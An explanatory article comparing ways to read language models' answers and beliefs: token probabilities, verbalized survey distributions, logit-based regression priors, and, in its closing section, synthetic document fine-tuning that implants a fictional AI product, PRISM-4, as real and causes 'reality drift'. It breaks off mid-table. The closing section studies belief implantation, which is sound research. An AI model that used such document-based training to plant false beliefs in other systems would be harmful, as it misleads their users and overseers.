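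Ansari multiplies each answer's score by the probability that the model stops after that answer. Suppose a model writes numbers digit by digit and gives "1" a probability of 0.6 as the first digit. This 0.6 includes replies that continue to 12 or 17. If the model stops after "1" only 5% of the time, the probability of the answer 1 is 0.03. For Qwen3 0.6B, this method gave valid answers a total probability of 0.150, close to the 0.144 that Ansari observed in 5,000 generated replies.

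However, whole-answer scores are still very low if the model would normally write something else first. In its default mode, the same Qwen3 model has a 0.99965 probability of starting with a reasoning marker, and all the valid integers together have a probability of about 6 × 10⁻¹⁵. Ansari had to switch the reasoning off, so the results may not apply to the model as people normally use it.

### Classifying the written reply

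To find out what answers users get from a model, including whether it refuses, a researcher has to generate a reply and classify the text. This takes more computation than reading the first-token probabilities, and each reply gives one choice instead of a distribution, so estimating probabilities requires many replies. With 50 replies, an estimated probability near one half has a standard error of about 7 percentage points.

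*Survey Response Generation* (Ahnert, Haensch and colleagues, 2025) compared these approaches by having ten models predict how individual people had answered political surveys. On three election surveys, classifying free replies raised the F1 score by 0.13 to 0.22 over first-token probabilities, while starting the reply with "My answer is" raised it by only 0.01 to 0.07. Making the model write one of the permitted options in a fixed format raised it by 0.15 to 0.24, slightly more than classifying free replies, and needed much less computation. On a fourth survey, about social change, no method differed from first-token probabilities by more than about 0.05. These scores measure how well the models predicted people's answers, so they don't show which method best captures a model's own answer.

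Written answers can also contain less information than token probabilities. In Guo and colleagues' forecasting task, Qwen3 14B wrote "70" for 232 of 240 passages. Users would have seen the written forecasts, but the probabilities measured after the supplied opening better separated the passages on which the reader succeeded from those on which it failed. Averaged over four models, the probabilities' AUROC was 0.077 higher.

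## Estimating public opinion from option probabilities

An opinion question about gun laws or religion has no correct answer, so researchers can't score a model's reply for accuracy. They can check whether the probabilities it gives the options match the shares of survey respondents who chose them. Researchers call this match distributional alignment. It matters to anyone who wants to test a survey on a model before paying human respondents.

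### OpinionQA

In *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023), Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues built OpinionQA, a test of 1,498 multiple-choice questions that the Pew Research Center had put to Americans. They gave nine models each question with lettered options and computed the restricted distribution over the letters. They call this the model's opinion distribution, although they don't think models have opinions of their own. They measured refusals separately, because "Refused" has no place on a scale from "a great deal" to "not at all".

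Total variation distance and Wasserstein distance are two common ways to compare such a distribution with survey results. Total variation distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two sets of shares, which equals the amount of probability that would have to move to turn one distribution into the other. Wasserstein distance also counts how many steps along the scale each part has to move. Santurkar and colleagues chose Wasserstein distance because total variation treats all wrong options alike. If every respondent answers "a great deal", a model that puts all its probability on "a fair amount" and one that puts it all on "not at all" both have a total variation distance of 1, but their Wasserstein distances are 1 and 3.

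With N options, the alignment score for a question is

score = 1 − Wasserstein distance / (N − 1)

and the researchers average it over all questions. The table compares three invented models with an invented survey result.

| | A great deal | A fair amount | Not much | Not at all | Total variation | Wasserstein | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.10 | – | – | – |
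| Certain of the top answer | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.60 | 1.0 | 0.67 |
| Certain of the second option | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.8 | 0.73 |
| Even split | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.5 | 0.83 |

The even split scores best, even though that split would be the same for any question, and the model that correctly identifies the most common answer scores worst.

Santurkar and colleagues found that each of 60 demographic groups resembled the general population more closely than any of the models did. OpenAI's base model davinci scored 0.792 for similarity to the opinions of political moderates, while the post-trained text-davinci-003 scored 0.705. The post-trained model typically assigned a probability of more than 0.99 to a single option, which lowers its score even when that option is the most popular.

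Some of a base model's advantage may come from spreading probability almost evenly across the options, so Davinci's higher score doesn't show that it had learned more about moderates. *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models* (2023) reports that, with the options in a fixed order, larger base models often did this regardless of how people had answered.

### Letters, samples and stated percentages

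A model can also write out the percentages it expects, such as "A: 25%, B: 20%, C: 45%, D: 10%". This is called a verbalized distribution. Meister, Guestrin and Hashimoto (2024), in *Benchmarking Distributional Alignment of Large Language Models*, compared it with letter probabilities and with a third method, in which the model writes a sequence of 30 letters as if drawing 30 respondents. They used OpinionQA, a set of international survey questions and a new survey about which books people would like to read. The prompts named a group, such as Democrats, and some also included that group's real answers to similar questions. These are the average total variation distances from the human answers, for the three models they tested with every method:

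| Method | GPT-4 | GPT-3.5 | Llama 3 70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Letter probabilities | 0.550 | 0.455 | 0.495 |
| Letter probabilities, temperature-scaled | 0.273 | 0.296 | 0.469 |
| Sequence of 30 letters | 0.278 | 0.318 | 0.328 |
| Verbalized distribution | 0.229 | 0.291 | 0.244 |

The raw letter probabilities were less accurate than an even split, which would have a distance of 0.363. But temperature scaling removed 0.277 of the 0.321 gap between GPT-4's letter probabilities and its verbalized distributions. Since scaling keeps the options in the same order, GPT-4's letter probabilities must have contained useful information but been much too sharp. Scaling hardly helped Llama.

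The verbalized distributions were not especially accurate either. On the two American datasets, GPT-4 had an average distance of 0.204, compared with 0.250 for crowd workers who guessed how a group had answered. But people are known to be poor at guessing the opinions of the opposing party, so doing better than the crowd workers is only weak evidence of accuracy.

Meister and colleagues told models the bias of a coin and asked them to simulate a flip, to separate knowing a distribution from sampling from it. The probabilities of "H" and "T" were far from the stated bias, while the distributions the models wrote out and the sequences of flips they generated were much closer. So a model's token probabilities can fail to match a distribution even when the prompt states it.

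Training can make a model's sampled answers match a target distribution more closely. In *Sample What You Say* (2026), the prompt lists a target probability for each survey answer, and the model has to draw answers at those rates. On the international survey questions, training lowered a small Qwen model's median error, a measure based on total variation, from 0.26 to 0.03. But this training doesn't make the target probabilities themselves more accurate.

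### "Speak vs. Know"

A verbalized distribution can match a survey well and still favour an answer the model wouldn't give if asked for just one. In *Speak vs. Know*, Liu, Kaneko and Chu (2026) measured how often this happens using the World Values Survey, which asks people in 66 countries and regions about subjects such as family, politics and religion. They call the letter probabilities the model's "behavior distribution" and the verbalized percentages its "knowledge distribution".

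Three post-trained models were each asked to answer for a particular country. The table gives the results for letter probabilities first, then for verbalized distributions.

| | Qwen2.5 72B | Llama 3.1 70B | OLMo 3.1 32B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alignment score | 0.765, 0.875 | 0.804, 0.865 | 0.779, 0.843 |
| Closeness of the top answer | 0.799, 0.809 | 0.813, 0.791 | 0.748, 0.765 |
| Entropy (no country named) | 0.168, 0.854 | 0.514, 0.827 | 0.415, 0.871 |
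| Questions with the same top answer | 64.9% | 62.5% | 60.5% |

The second row compares only the most probable option with the most common human answer. An exact match scores 1, and the score falls in proportion to the distance between the two answers on the scale. The two methods did about equally well on this measure, so the verbalized distributions scored higher on alignment mainly because of how they spread probability across the options.

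Entropy measures how evenly a distribution is spread across the options, and is scaled here so that an even split scores 1. The distributions of people's answers averaged 0.766. The letter probabilities were much more concentrated than people's answers, and the verbalized distributions were somewhat flatter.

On average, the two top answers differed on 37% of questions, even though the closeness scores were similar. A researcher who uses verbalized percentages to choose a model and then has it answer one question at a time may therefore get answers that don't follow the percentages.

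### Mixing the two distributions

Liu and colleagues propose a weighted average that keeps roughly the shape of the verbalized distribution but usually has the same top answer as the letter probabilities:

mixture = w × letter probabilities + (1 − w) × verbalized distribution

They illustrate the two answer formats with a question about how important family is. The letter probabilities are 0.21 for "very important", 0.65 for "rather important", 0.10 for "not very important" and 0.04 for "not at all important". The verbalized percentages are 40%, 35%, 15% and 10%. With a weight of w = 0.2 on the letter probabilities, the mixture is 0.36, 0.41, 0.14 and 0.09, so "rather important" now leads. Any weight above about 0.10 would give the same leader, because "rather important" leads "very important" by 0.44 in the letter probabilities and trails it by only 0.05 in the verbalized percentages.

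In practice, each model has one weight per dataset, so some questions still end up with a different top answer. The researchers choose the weight by minimising

distance from the verbalized distribution + λ × penalty

The distance is total variation. The penalty is zero if the answer with the highest letter probability also has the highest probability in the mixture. Otherwise, the penalty is the difference between the mixture's highest probability and the probability it gives that answer. A larger λ makes the top answers agree more often but moves the mixture further from the shape of the verbalized distribution.

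The researchers tested this on six models and the three datasets that Meister and colleagues had used. These are the averages:

| | Same top answer as the letters | Total variation from people |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized distribution | 71.6% | 0.288 |
| Mixture | 95.6% | 0.338 |
| Letter probabilities | 100% (by definition) | 0.507 |

The 0.507 follows from the combined scores that Liu and colleagues report for each model. The mixture increases agreement by 24 percentage points but also increases distance by 0.05. Its average entropy of 0.73 is close to the 0.75 for people, although the fitting procedure does not use entropy.

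Whether this is a good trade depends on how much each quantity matters. Liu and colleagues subtract the distance from the rate of agreement, weighting them equally. They also pick λ to maximise this difference, which requires survey data. By this measure, the mixture beat both of its components in 17 of 18 combinations of model and dataset when the prompt named a group. With Wasserstein distance, it did so in 13. This is because the option whose letter has the highest probability is usually next to the most common human answer, and Wasserstein distance penalises errors between neighbouring options only lightly.

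The mixture is also not a distribution that any model produces. Liu and colleagues object that a verbalized distribution can differ from the distribution of the model's sampled answers. The mixture has the same problem, except for its top answer.

### Why Mongolia ranked second

When the prompt named no country, Mongolia was the second-best match for OLMo's verbalized distributions, although the model had seen almost no Mongolian text. In *On the Alignment of Large Language Models with Global Human Opinion* (Liu, Kaneko and Chu, 2025), the same team had found a surprisingly good match between Mongolia and DeepSeek-R1. They suggested that DeepSeek-R1 might have picked up Mongolian attitudes indirectly, for example from regional media.

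"Speak vs. Know" offers a simpler explanation, which is that Mongolians' answers are spread almost evenly over the options. We can check this by comparing OLMo's scores with those of an even split:

| | Mongolia | United States | Myanmar |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo, verbalized | 0.888 | 0.892 | 0.767 |
| Even split | 0.863 | 0.800 | 0.750 |
| Difference | 0.025 | 0.092 | 0.017 |

OLMo's scores for Mongolia and the United States are almost equal, but its advantage over an even split is nearly four times as large for the United States. By that measure, Mongolia looks more like Myanmar, which is near the bottom of the ranking. A country's score therefore needs that country's even-split baseline next to it.

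With the mixture, Mongolia fell from second to tenth for OLMo and by an average of 11 places across the six models. To test whether the new rankings were better, Liu and colleagues compared countries' alignment scores with the models' accuracy on questions about everyday culture. In 10 of 12 comparisons, the mixture's scores correlated more strongly with this accuracy than the verbalized scores did. This result only modestly supports the new rankings, because all 12 comparisons use the same 11 countries, and Mongolia doesn't seem to be one of them. A model can also answer questions about a country's food and holidays correctly but estimate its political opinions poorly.

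### Are these "knowledge" and "behaviour"?

The two distributions come from different prompts, and writing down percentages is as much behaviour as choosing a letter, though the names suggest that a model knows one distribution and acts on the other. One prompt asks for the distribution of a group's answers, and the other asks for a single letter. For countries, the second prompt also asks the model to answer as "a typical respondent". The most typical answer is the most common one, so a model that follows this instruction well should put nearly all its probability on one option. Part of the difference in entropy may therefore arise because the prompts ask different questions, as with the several correct probabilities for "heads" in the first section. This can't explain the whole difference, because the letter probabilities were also concentrated when the prompt named no group, and the two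 methods often gave different answers as the most common.

The letter probabilities may also fail to predict what a model writes in a normal conversation. They determine its answer when the prompt restricts the answer to one character and the program always picks the most probable token. Otherwise, the most probable letter can differ from the answer the model writes, as Wang and colleagues found on OpinionQA.

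Grief-Albert, Bo and colleagues (2026), in *Emulate or Estimate?*, avoided letters by having models answer 59 economic survey questions in their own words, as if in an interview. A second model then matched each reply to an option. The researchers also asked for verbalized distributions. These are the average total variation distances from the human answers:

| Model | Aggregated replies: base, post-trained | Verbalized: base, post-trained |
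|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 14B | 0.263, 0.458 | 0.236, 0.213 |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.248, 0.372 | 0.278, 0.285 |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.274, 0.427 | 0.223, 0.185 |

Post-training made the aggregated replies worse for all three models, even though the researchers sampled the post-trained versions at a temperature of 1.5 to get more variety. Reading option letters therefore does not fully explain the concentration that Liu and colleagues found. Post-training improved the verbalized distributions for two of the three models.

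The base models' replies look unimpressive by this measure, since an even split would have a distance of 0.271. They did better than an even split on Wasserstein distance, at 0.415 to 0.457 compared with 0.582. They also reproduced which groups resemble one another, but shrank the differences between groups to about 70% of their real size. The post-trained models roughly doubled those differences, which suggests stereotyping.

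### Economic games and air travel

*BehaviorBench* (Huang, Xie and colleagues, 2026) found a similar gap outside opinion surveys. It compared verbalized distributions with repeated individual answers, neither of which uses logits, on nine tasks based on economic games and personality tests. Most general-purpose models had a lower Wasserstein distance when they stated the distribution. For first moves in the games, on a scale from 0 to 100, the distance fell from 26.7 with repeated answers to 8.9 with a verbalized distribution for Claude Opus 5, and from 21.3 to 5.4 for Gemini 3.1 Pro.

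The results for the dictator game suggest why. In this game, one player decides how to split a sum of money with another. All nine closed models had the same error, 25.8, as they would if they all chose the same split every time. People's choices vary much more. Across the nine tasks, the spread of answers from the leading general-purpose models was only 53% to 70% of the human spread.

Verbalized distributions weren't always better. When the task was to infer people's ages from their personality scores, Claude Opus 5 had a distance of 5.9 with a verbalized distribution and 3.7 with individual answers. Centaur-70B, a model trained on data from psychology experiments, reproduced 93% of the human spread in its individual answers but ranked last when asked to state the distributions.

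A verbalized distribution can also be stable without being right. In *Evaluating LLM-Generated Preference Distributions*, Huang, Diggans and colleagues (2026) asked models how likely a traveller was to fly to each of 300 American airports, repeating each request up to 20 times. The most probable destinations stabilized after a few repetitions, but they differed between models. The Llama models with 70 billion and 405 billion parameters gave the same most likely destination for only 30% of 20 traveller profiles, and the 8 billion and 70 billion models did so for 5%.

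The study had no data on real travellers' choices, so it can't show which model was closest. But if two models give different distributions for the same travellers, at least one must be wrong, so a repeatable answer is not enough to show that a model's estimate matches people's preferences.

### Learning the mapping from data

All these methods treat a model's probabilities as shares of people, adjusted by at most a temperature or a weight. A researcher with some human answers can instead fit a regression that predicts the shares from the logits. Giobergia did this in *MINDS at GSI:detect* for a 2026 competition on gender stereotypes in Italian texts. Four people had judged whether each text contained a stereotype, and the task was to predict the fraction who said yes.

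Giobergia put 20 labelled examples in the prompt of Qwen2.5 14B, asked for "sì" (yes) or "no", and used the logits of these two words as inputs to a regression fitted on another 180 labelled texts. In one illustration, one of the four annotators saw a stereotype in a sentence saying that men and women are equally intelligent and capable. The logits are 32 for "no" and 24 for "sì". Normalizing over these two words alone would give "sì" a probability of only 0.0003, but the regression predicts 0.235, close to the true share of 0.25. This method only requires the model's probability to be related to the share of annotators who see a stereotype, not equal to it.

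These are mean squared errors on 810 new texts:

| Method | Error |
|---|---|
| Always predicting 0.5 | 0.180 |
| Qwen3 14B, no examples | 0.150 |
| Giobergia's best competition entry | 0.129 |
| The same method with a corrected prompt | 0.110 |
| GPT-5, no examples (winner) | 0.077 |

The competition entry had mistakenly used a prompt about misogyny. It still ranked 22nd, above several of the organisers' baselines, and correcting the prompt reduced the error by 14%. The comparison with Qwen3 doesn't isolate the benefit of the regression, because the model and the number of examples also differ.

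With only four annotators, the target is also imprecise. If half of all readers would see a stereotype in a text, the fraction among four randomly chosen readers has a variance of 0.0625, so even a prediction equal to the true share would have an average squared error of 0.0625. A regression is also specific to the annotators, prompt and model it was fitted on, so it needs new human labels when any of these changes.

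## LoID: turning log-odds into priors for a regression

Giobergia used the logits of two words as a regression's input data. In *What LLMs Know but Don't Say*, Rezaeimanesh, Thind and colleagues (2026) use such logits before fitting the regression to any data, to estimate how strongly each input should affect the outcome. Their method, LoID (Logit-Informed Distributions), is meant for fields like medicine and finance, where the available records often cover only part of the population.

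A logistic regression predicts the log-odds of an outcome as a weighted sum of features such as age or blood pressure, and the weights are called coefficients. If the training sample leaves out a group, the coefficients can be badly wrong for the population as a whole. In one test, the researchers trained a regression on a random sample of Americans to predict who earns more than $50,000 a year, and it had an AUROC of 0.809. When they removed everyone under 28 from the training data, the AUROC fell to 0.414, below the 0.5 expected from random guessing.

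More data from the same restricted group would not solve this. *LLM knowledge for improved Out-of-Distribution Tabular Prediction* (Langseth, Hellton and Hammer, 2026) explains that nothing in such a sample shows which of its patterns also hold elsewhere, so the missing information has to come from outside. A Bayesian prior can supply it. The prior is a probability distribution that describes which values of a coefficient are plausible before we look at the data. Bayes' rule combines the prior with the data, and the more data there is, the less the prior affects the result. Statisticians traditionally get informative priors by interviewing experts, which is slow, whereas LoID gets them from a language model.

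### From two words to a coefficient

For each feature, the researchers write ten prompts that stop just before a word for the direction of the effect, such as "The impact of patient's age on risk of stroke is". For each prompt, they compute the log-odds from the restricted distribution over "positive" and "negative" as the next token. The prior for the feature's coefficient is a normal distribution with the mean and standard deviation of these ten log-odds.

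Suppose three prompts give "positive" restricted probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9. The log-odds are 1.39, 0.85 and 2.20, with a mean of 1.48 and a sample standard deviation of 0.68. The prior therefore gives a 95% probability that the coefficient lies between about 0.1 and 2.8.

Suppose the restricted sample alone gives a coefficient of −0.5, with a standard error of 1. For a single coefficient, the combined estimate is roughly a weighted average of the prior mean and the sample estimate. The prior's weight is one divided by its squared standard deviation, about 2.2, and the sample's is one divided by its squared standard error, which is 1. The combined estimate is therefore 0.85, so the sign changes from negative to positive. If a larger sample gave the same coefficient with a standard error of 0.2, its weight would be 25 and the combined estimate would be −0.34.

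A hospital dataset of 508 patients with head and neck cancer shows why this might be useful. Of the patients whose cancer returned, 88% did not use marijuana, compared with 74% of the others, so a regression could learn that marijuana protects against recurrence. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues think the pattern probably comes from sampling bias or confounding. A prior with a positive mean would pull the coefficient towards marijuana increasing the risk.

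### AutoElicit and LLM Processes

*AutoElicit* (Capstick, Krishnan and Barnaghi, 2024) asks a language model for its best guess of each coefficient's mean and standard deviation. It repeats the request with 100 rewordings of the task and combines the answers into a mixture of 100 normal distributions. AutoElicit relies on the uncertainty that the model states, while LoID infers uncertainty from how much the model's word preference changes between prompts. In the paper's own tests, which included GPT-4 Turbo, these priors generally beat a standard one. When predicting urinary tract infections in people with dementia, AutoElicit needed fewer labelled cases than the standard prior, so it reached good accuracy more than six months earlier in the study.

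*LLM Processes* (2024) has the language model predict each new outcome directly from a description of the task and some examples, without a regression. This requires running the model for every new case, whereas the priors for a regression only have to be extracted once.

### The test on 15 datasets

Rezaeimanesh and colleagues compared the three methods on ten datasets with yes-or-no outcomes and five with numerical ones. For each dataset, they removed part of the training data based on one feature, such as age, and tested the regression on a random sample of the whole population. They also trained an "oracle" regression on the full training data. The standard prior in the table is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, which favours small coefficients but uses no knowledge about the features.

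| Dataset | No prior | Standard prior | LoID | AutoElicit | LLM Processes | Oracle |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *AUROC, higher is better* | | | | | | |
| Adult income | 0.414 | 0.510 | 0.745 | 0.514 | 0.731 | 0.809 |
| Head and neck cancer | 0.542 | 0.567 | 0.696 | 0.609 | 0.540 | 0.998 |
| Kidney disease | 0.822 | 0.715 | 0.901 | 0.320 | 0.590 | 0.993 |
| Heart failure | 0.746 | 0.742 | 0.753 | 0.762 | 0.608 | 0.849 |
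| Bank marketing | 0.780 | 0.780 | 0.652 | 0.692 | 0.498 | 0.878 |
| *Mean squared error, lower is better* | | | | | | |
| Concrete strength | 469 | 166 | 121 | 1,974 | 137 | 98 |
| Power plant output | 515 | 24 | 510 | 47 | 463 | 21 |

LoID did better than the regression without a prior on 13 of the 15 datasets and recovered 42% of the gap to the oracle on average. This average counts the two datasets on which LoID did worse, bank marketing and bicycle rentals, as zero. If they count as losses, it falls to about 33%. The standard prior recovered 18%, or about 11% with losses included, so LoID is ahead either way. The researchers used four datasets to choose the language model and the number of prompts, but the average for the other 11 is still about 41%, so tuning doesn't explain LoID's advantage.

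How LoID compares with a standard prior varies greatly between datasets. On concrete strength, LoID recovered 94% of the gap and the standard prior recovered 82%. On adult income, LoID recovered 84% and the standard prior 24%. On power plant output, LoID recovered only 1%, while the standard prior recovered nearly all of it.

LoID beat AutoElicit on 11 datasets and LLM Processes on 13. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues attribute AutoElicit's poor results to overconfident stated priors. But LoID needs access to logits, so they ran all three methods on open models with 8 to 27 billion parameters. These models may be worse than GPT-4 Turbo at stating a sensible coefficient in numbers, so the comparison doesn't show which method is better with the strongest models.

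The researchers chose tasks on which restricting the training data hurts performance, so the 42% is not an estimate of what LoID would recover on a typical dataset. They also restricted each dataset in only one way. Five runs gave the same results because LoID involves no random text generation, but a different sample of patients could still change the outcome. The heart failure dataset has 299 patients, which leaves about 60 for testing, far too few to distinguish 0.753 from 0.746.

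Langseth and colleagues measured this kind of variation for a related method, in which language models write out coefficients 50 times. On Boston house prices, their best prior lowered the error by 7.9% on average, but the 95% range for a single run went from a 0.6% increase to an 18.9% reduction.

### Changing the model and the wording

The choice of language model matters a lot. The table shows the average AUROC on the four datasets that Rezaeimanesh and colleagues used for tuning. The average is 0.585 with no prior and 0.611 with the standard prior.

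| Language model | LoID | AutoElicit | LLM Processes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 27B | 0.714 | 0.633 | 0.553 |
| Llama 3 8B | 0.671 | 0.633 | 0.577 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.668 | 0.612 | 0.551 |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | 0.604 | 0.621 | 0.512 |

With Qwen, LoID did slightly worse than AutoElicit and the standard prior. Gemma 3 did worse than the older Gemma 2, and its priors were often more confident. The researchers suggest that this confidence gave its mistaken preferences too much influence.

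Rewording the features lowered LoID's average score from 0.714 to between 0.664 and 0.707. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues call the method robust to such changes, but its score dropped a lot on one dataset, where the task was to predict whether people would donate blood again. LoID scored 0.663 there with the original wording and 0.567 to 0.593 with the three alternatives. The regression without a prior scored 0.572, so most of the gain depended on the original wording.

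Adding a relevant explanation to the prompt also made the priors worse on average. For heart failure, one explanation said that a higher ejection fraction, the share of blood the heart pumps out with each beat, indicates a better outlook. With such explanations, the AUROC fell from 0.753 to 0.638, well below the 0.746 without a prior. The researchers suspect that the extra text steers the model towards producing an answer instead of revealing its underlying preference. Alternatively, the explanations may have made the preferences so strong that the coefficients became too large. Either way, the log-odds depend on the prompt as well as on what the model has learned about the feature.

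The researchers also tried measuring uncertainty by the average entropy of the two words' probabilities, which is highest when the words are equally likely. This lowered the average AUROC from 0.714 to 0.661. But the entropy of two options can't exceed 0.69, so this method can't produce a wide prior. The comparison favours measuring uncertainty by variation across paraphrases, but part of the difference may come from the width of the priors.

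### Strong preferences and large effects

LoID's central step is to treat the log-odds of a word as a regression coefficient. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues justify this by noting that both can take any value, positive or negative. But the log-odds measure the model's confidence in the direction of an effect, not the effect's size. In the worked example, the model's odds for "positive" are about 4.4 to 1, so the prior predicts that raising the feature by one standard deviation multiplies the odds of the outcome by about 4.4. A model could assign a probability near 1 to a feature raising a risk and also encode that the increase is tiny. LoID would still give that feature a large coefficient.

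In a linear regression, the right coefficient also depends on the units of the outcome. Measuring a power plant's output in kilowatts instead of megawatts makes every coefficient 1,000 times as large but doesn't change the probability of "positive".

The classification results give little evidence about the coefficients' overall size, because AUROC depends only on how the regression ranks people, and doubling every coefficient leaves the ranking unchanged. These tests mainly check whether the coefficients have the right signs and relative sizes. Mean squared error does depend on overall size, and the prior failed on this measure for the power plant, where Rezaeimanesh and colleagues found that the priors had the right directions but the wrong magnitudes. Langseth and colleagues take only the pattern of the coefficients and their relative uncertainty from the language model, and use the training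 data to decide how strongly the prior should count.

### Agreement between paraphrases

A small standard deviation means the paraphrases gave similar log-odds, but those log-odds can all be wrong in the same way. If every prompt triggers the same misconception or habit of wording, LoID produces a narrow prior around the wrong value.

The formula also produces a narrow prior when the model has no information about whether a feature matters. Suppose three prompts about such a feature give "positive" probabilities of 0.50, 0.52 and 0.48. The log-odds are 0, 0.08 and −0.08, so the prior has a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 0.08. This implies near certainty that the feature has almost no effect. Probabilities of 0.98, 0.99 and 0.995 give a much larger standard deviation of 0.70, because small changes in probability near 1 produce large changes in log-odds.

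This may help explain why LoID scored 0.652 on bank marketing while the standard prior scored 0.780. The task is to predict which customers will open a deposit account after a sales call. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues say the model had no relevant knowledge and produced priors near zero, which they interpret as maximal uncertainty. But priors that were merely uncertain should have done about as well as the standard prior, so LoID's priors must have been wrong, too narrow or both.

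Langseth and colleagues found mixed evidence on whether consistent answers are reliable. On Boston house prices, Claude Opus 4.5 gave the same coefficient in all 50 answers for four of the 11 features, and using this consistency as a measure of confidence improved predictions. On cancer deaths in American counties, the coefficients that the models gave most consistently were not the ones that held up best in other regions. They also note that identical answers may come from remembering a well-known dataset. Rezaeimanesh and colleagues addressed this concern with the unpublished head and neck cancer data. LoID improved the AUROC on that data from 0.542 to 0.696, so memorised data can't explain all of its gains.

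### The general frequency of "positive"

A model may give "positive" a higher probability than "negative" after "The impact of … is", whatever the feature. A 4-to-1 bias would add 1.39 to the log-odds for every feature. In the worked example, only 0.09 of the mean of 1.48 would then come from the feature itself, and a feature with a true coefficient of −0.5 would get a prior mean of 0.89. Averaging over paraphrases doesn't remove a bias they share. The words are also ambiguous. High blood pressure has a "positive" effect on stroke risk in the statistical sense, but many writers would call the effect "negative" because it is bad for the patient.

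Rezaeimanesh and colleagues tried to write sentences that favour neither word, but they didn't use contextual calibration, which would measure any remaining preference with a meaningless feature name and subtract it. Beating the standard prior doesn't rule out such a preference. Age, education and hours worked all tend to go with higher income, so a prior that made every coefficient positive might also have helped on the income data.

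Langseth and colleagues used a control that would help here. They randomly shuffled the coefficients between features or flipped their signs, then repeated the test. If a prior helps only because most coefficients should be positive, shuffling should do little harm. The original priors did significantly better than the altered ones in 20 of 24 comparisons, so the match between coefficients and features mattered. But the language model wrote these coefficients out as text, so the experiment doesn't test LoID's log-odds. The prompts also included the researchers' own hints about the signs of the most important coefficients, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the information came from the model.

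### What a useful prior shows about belief

LoID's gains are good evidence that the probabilities of "positive" and "negative" contain information about how features relate to outcomes. They are weaker evidence that the prior describes what the model believes about a coefficient. A prior can improve predictions even if it has the right signs but the wrong sizes. It may also help because a preference for "positive" shared across features happens to suit the dataset, or because it stabilises a regression with little data. On three of Langseth and colleagues' five datasets, their priors improved predictions for the original population at least as much as for the new one, so the gains there did not come specifically from information about which patterns hold elsewhere.

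A prior can be harmful even when it comes from a true belief. One of the model's beliefs behind the power plant priors was that hotter air lowers a turbine's output, which is true in general, but LoID turned it into a coefficient of the wrong size for that plant.

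## Measuring implanted false beliefs with logits, samples and linear probes

The tests so far compared a model's scores with facts, labels or survey answers, without an independent record of what the model believed. Researchers who train a belief into a model at least know what they tried to make it believe, so they can check whether different measurements detect it. *Pre-training Interventions, Ex Post Facto* (Nutter, Roytburg and colleagues, 2026) compares three measurements this way: the logits of chosen words, the model's sampled answers, and linear probes on its internal activations.

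### Training on synthetic documents

To implant a belief, researchers have a language model write thousands of documents set in a world where the belief is true, such as news articles, reports and letters. They then train the target model to predict these documents word by word, as in pre-training. This method is called synthetic document fine-tuning.

Nutter and colleagues used about 40,000 documents for each of four behaviours, such as caring strongly about animal welfare. The documents attribute the behaviour to PRISM-4, a fictional language model from a fictional company called Nexus Research. One document is a letter about a disputed $12,750 bill for PRISM-4's writing services. If the training works, the trained model shows the behaviour and also treats PRISM-4 and Nexus Research as real.

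Researchers usually apply this training to a model that has already been post-trained. Nutter and colleagues compared this with an alternative they call grafting. They trained the base model on the documents, then added the resulting parameter changes to the post-trained model. Grafting avoids repeating the expensive post-training.

### "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional?"

Tavoxidine is a made-up name that doesn't appear in the documents. To test whether a model treats it as real, Nutter and colleagues gave it the prompt "Is Tavoxidine real or fictional? It is" and compared the probabilities of "real" and "fictional", rescaled to sum to one. They averaged the result over seven phrasings, with alternatives like "imaginary" and "made up", and over several system prompts, the instructions that come before a conversation.

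They did this for 50 real people, places and things, 49 from well-known fiction, 47 made-up ones, and five names for PRISM-4 and its maker. They had tried 15 phrasings and kept those where the original models' scores for real and made-up names differed by more than 50 percentage points. With one rejected phrasing, "In truth, Tavoxidine is", followed by "real" or "not real", the difference was about zero. Choosing phrasings this way makes the original models look good at telling real names from made-up ones, but it doesn't obviously favour either training method.

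Both methods implanted the intended belief. For Qwen3 14B, the average score for PRISM-4 and its maker rose from 25% to 95% with ordinary training and 98% with grafting. But the model also became more likely to call other invented things real, a side effect Nutter and colleagues call reality drift. The original model gave the Tyrell Corporation, the android manufacturer in *Blade Runner*, a 3% chance of being real. This rose to 53% after ordinary training and 18% after grafting. For Harry Potter, the figures were 1%, 55% and 25%.

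The averages don't fit one possible explanation, label bias, in which the training made the word "real" more probable after any name. In a sample of 125 names, ordinary training raised the score for made-up names from 5.7% to 60.1%, an increase of about 3.2 in log-odds. The same increase would have taken real names from 91.3% to over 99%, but they rose only to 91.5%. The model had therefore become worse at telling the two groups apart, at least as measured by these words.

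Implanting a belief can cause less drift than this. In another experiment, Nutter and colleagues trained a base model on the documents and then post-trained it themselves. That model gave PRISM-4 and its maker a score of about 95%, but its score for made-up names was only 5 points higher than in a model trained without the documents.

### Comparing logits with sampled answers

The median combined probability of the two label words was below 0.05 for four of the seven phrasings on Qwen and five on Llama 3.3 70B, so the scores might have been based on replies that the models would rarely give. To check this, Nutter and colleagues sampled eight replies to each combination of name, phrasing and system prompt, and had Claude Haiku 4.5 judge whether each reply said that the thing existed. The table gives the average "real" scores for Qwen, including those from the linear probes discussed below.

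| Names and measurement | Original model | Ordinary training | Grafting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real: logits | 91.3% | 91.5% | 90.9% |
| Real: sampled answers | 99.7% | 98.5% | 97.9% |
| Real: linear probes | 76% | 60% | 67% |
| Made-up: logits | 5.7% | 60.1% | 22.8% |
| Made-up: sampled answers | 1.4% | 58.2% | 10.5% |
| Made-up: linear probes | 45% | 50% | 48% |
| Well-known fiction: logits | 6.5% | 52.8% | 28.6% |
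| Well-known fiction: sampled answers | 0.9% | 30.3% | 8.1% |

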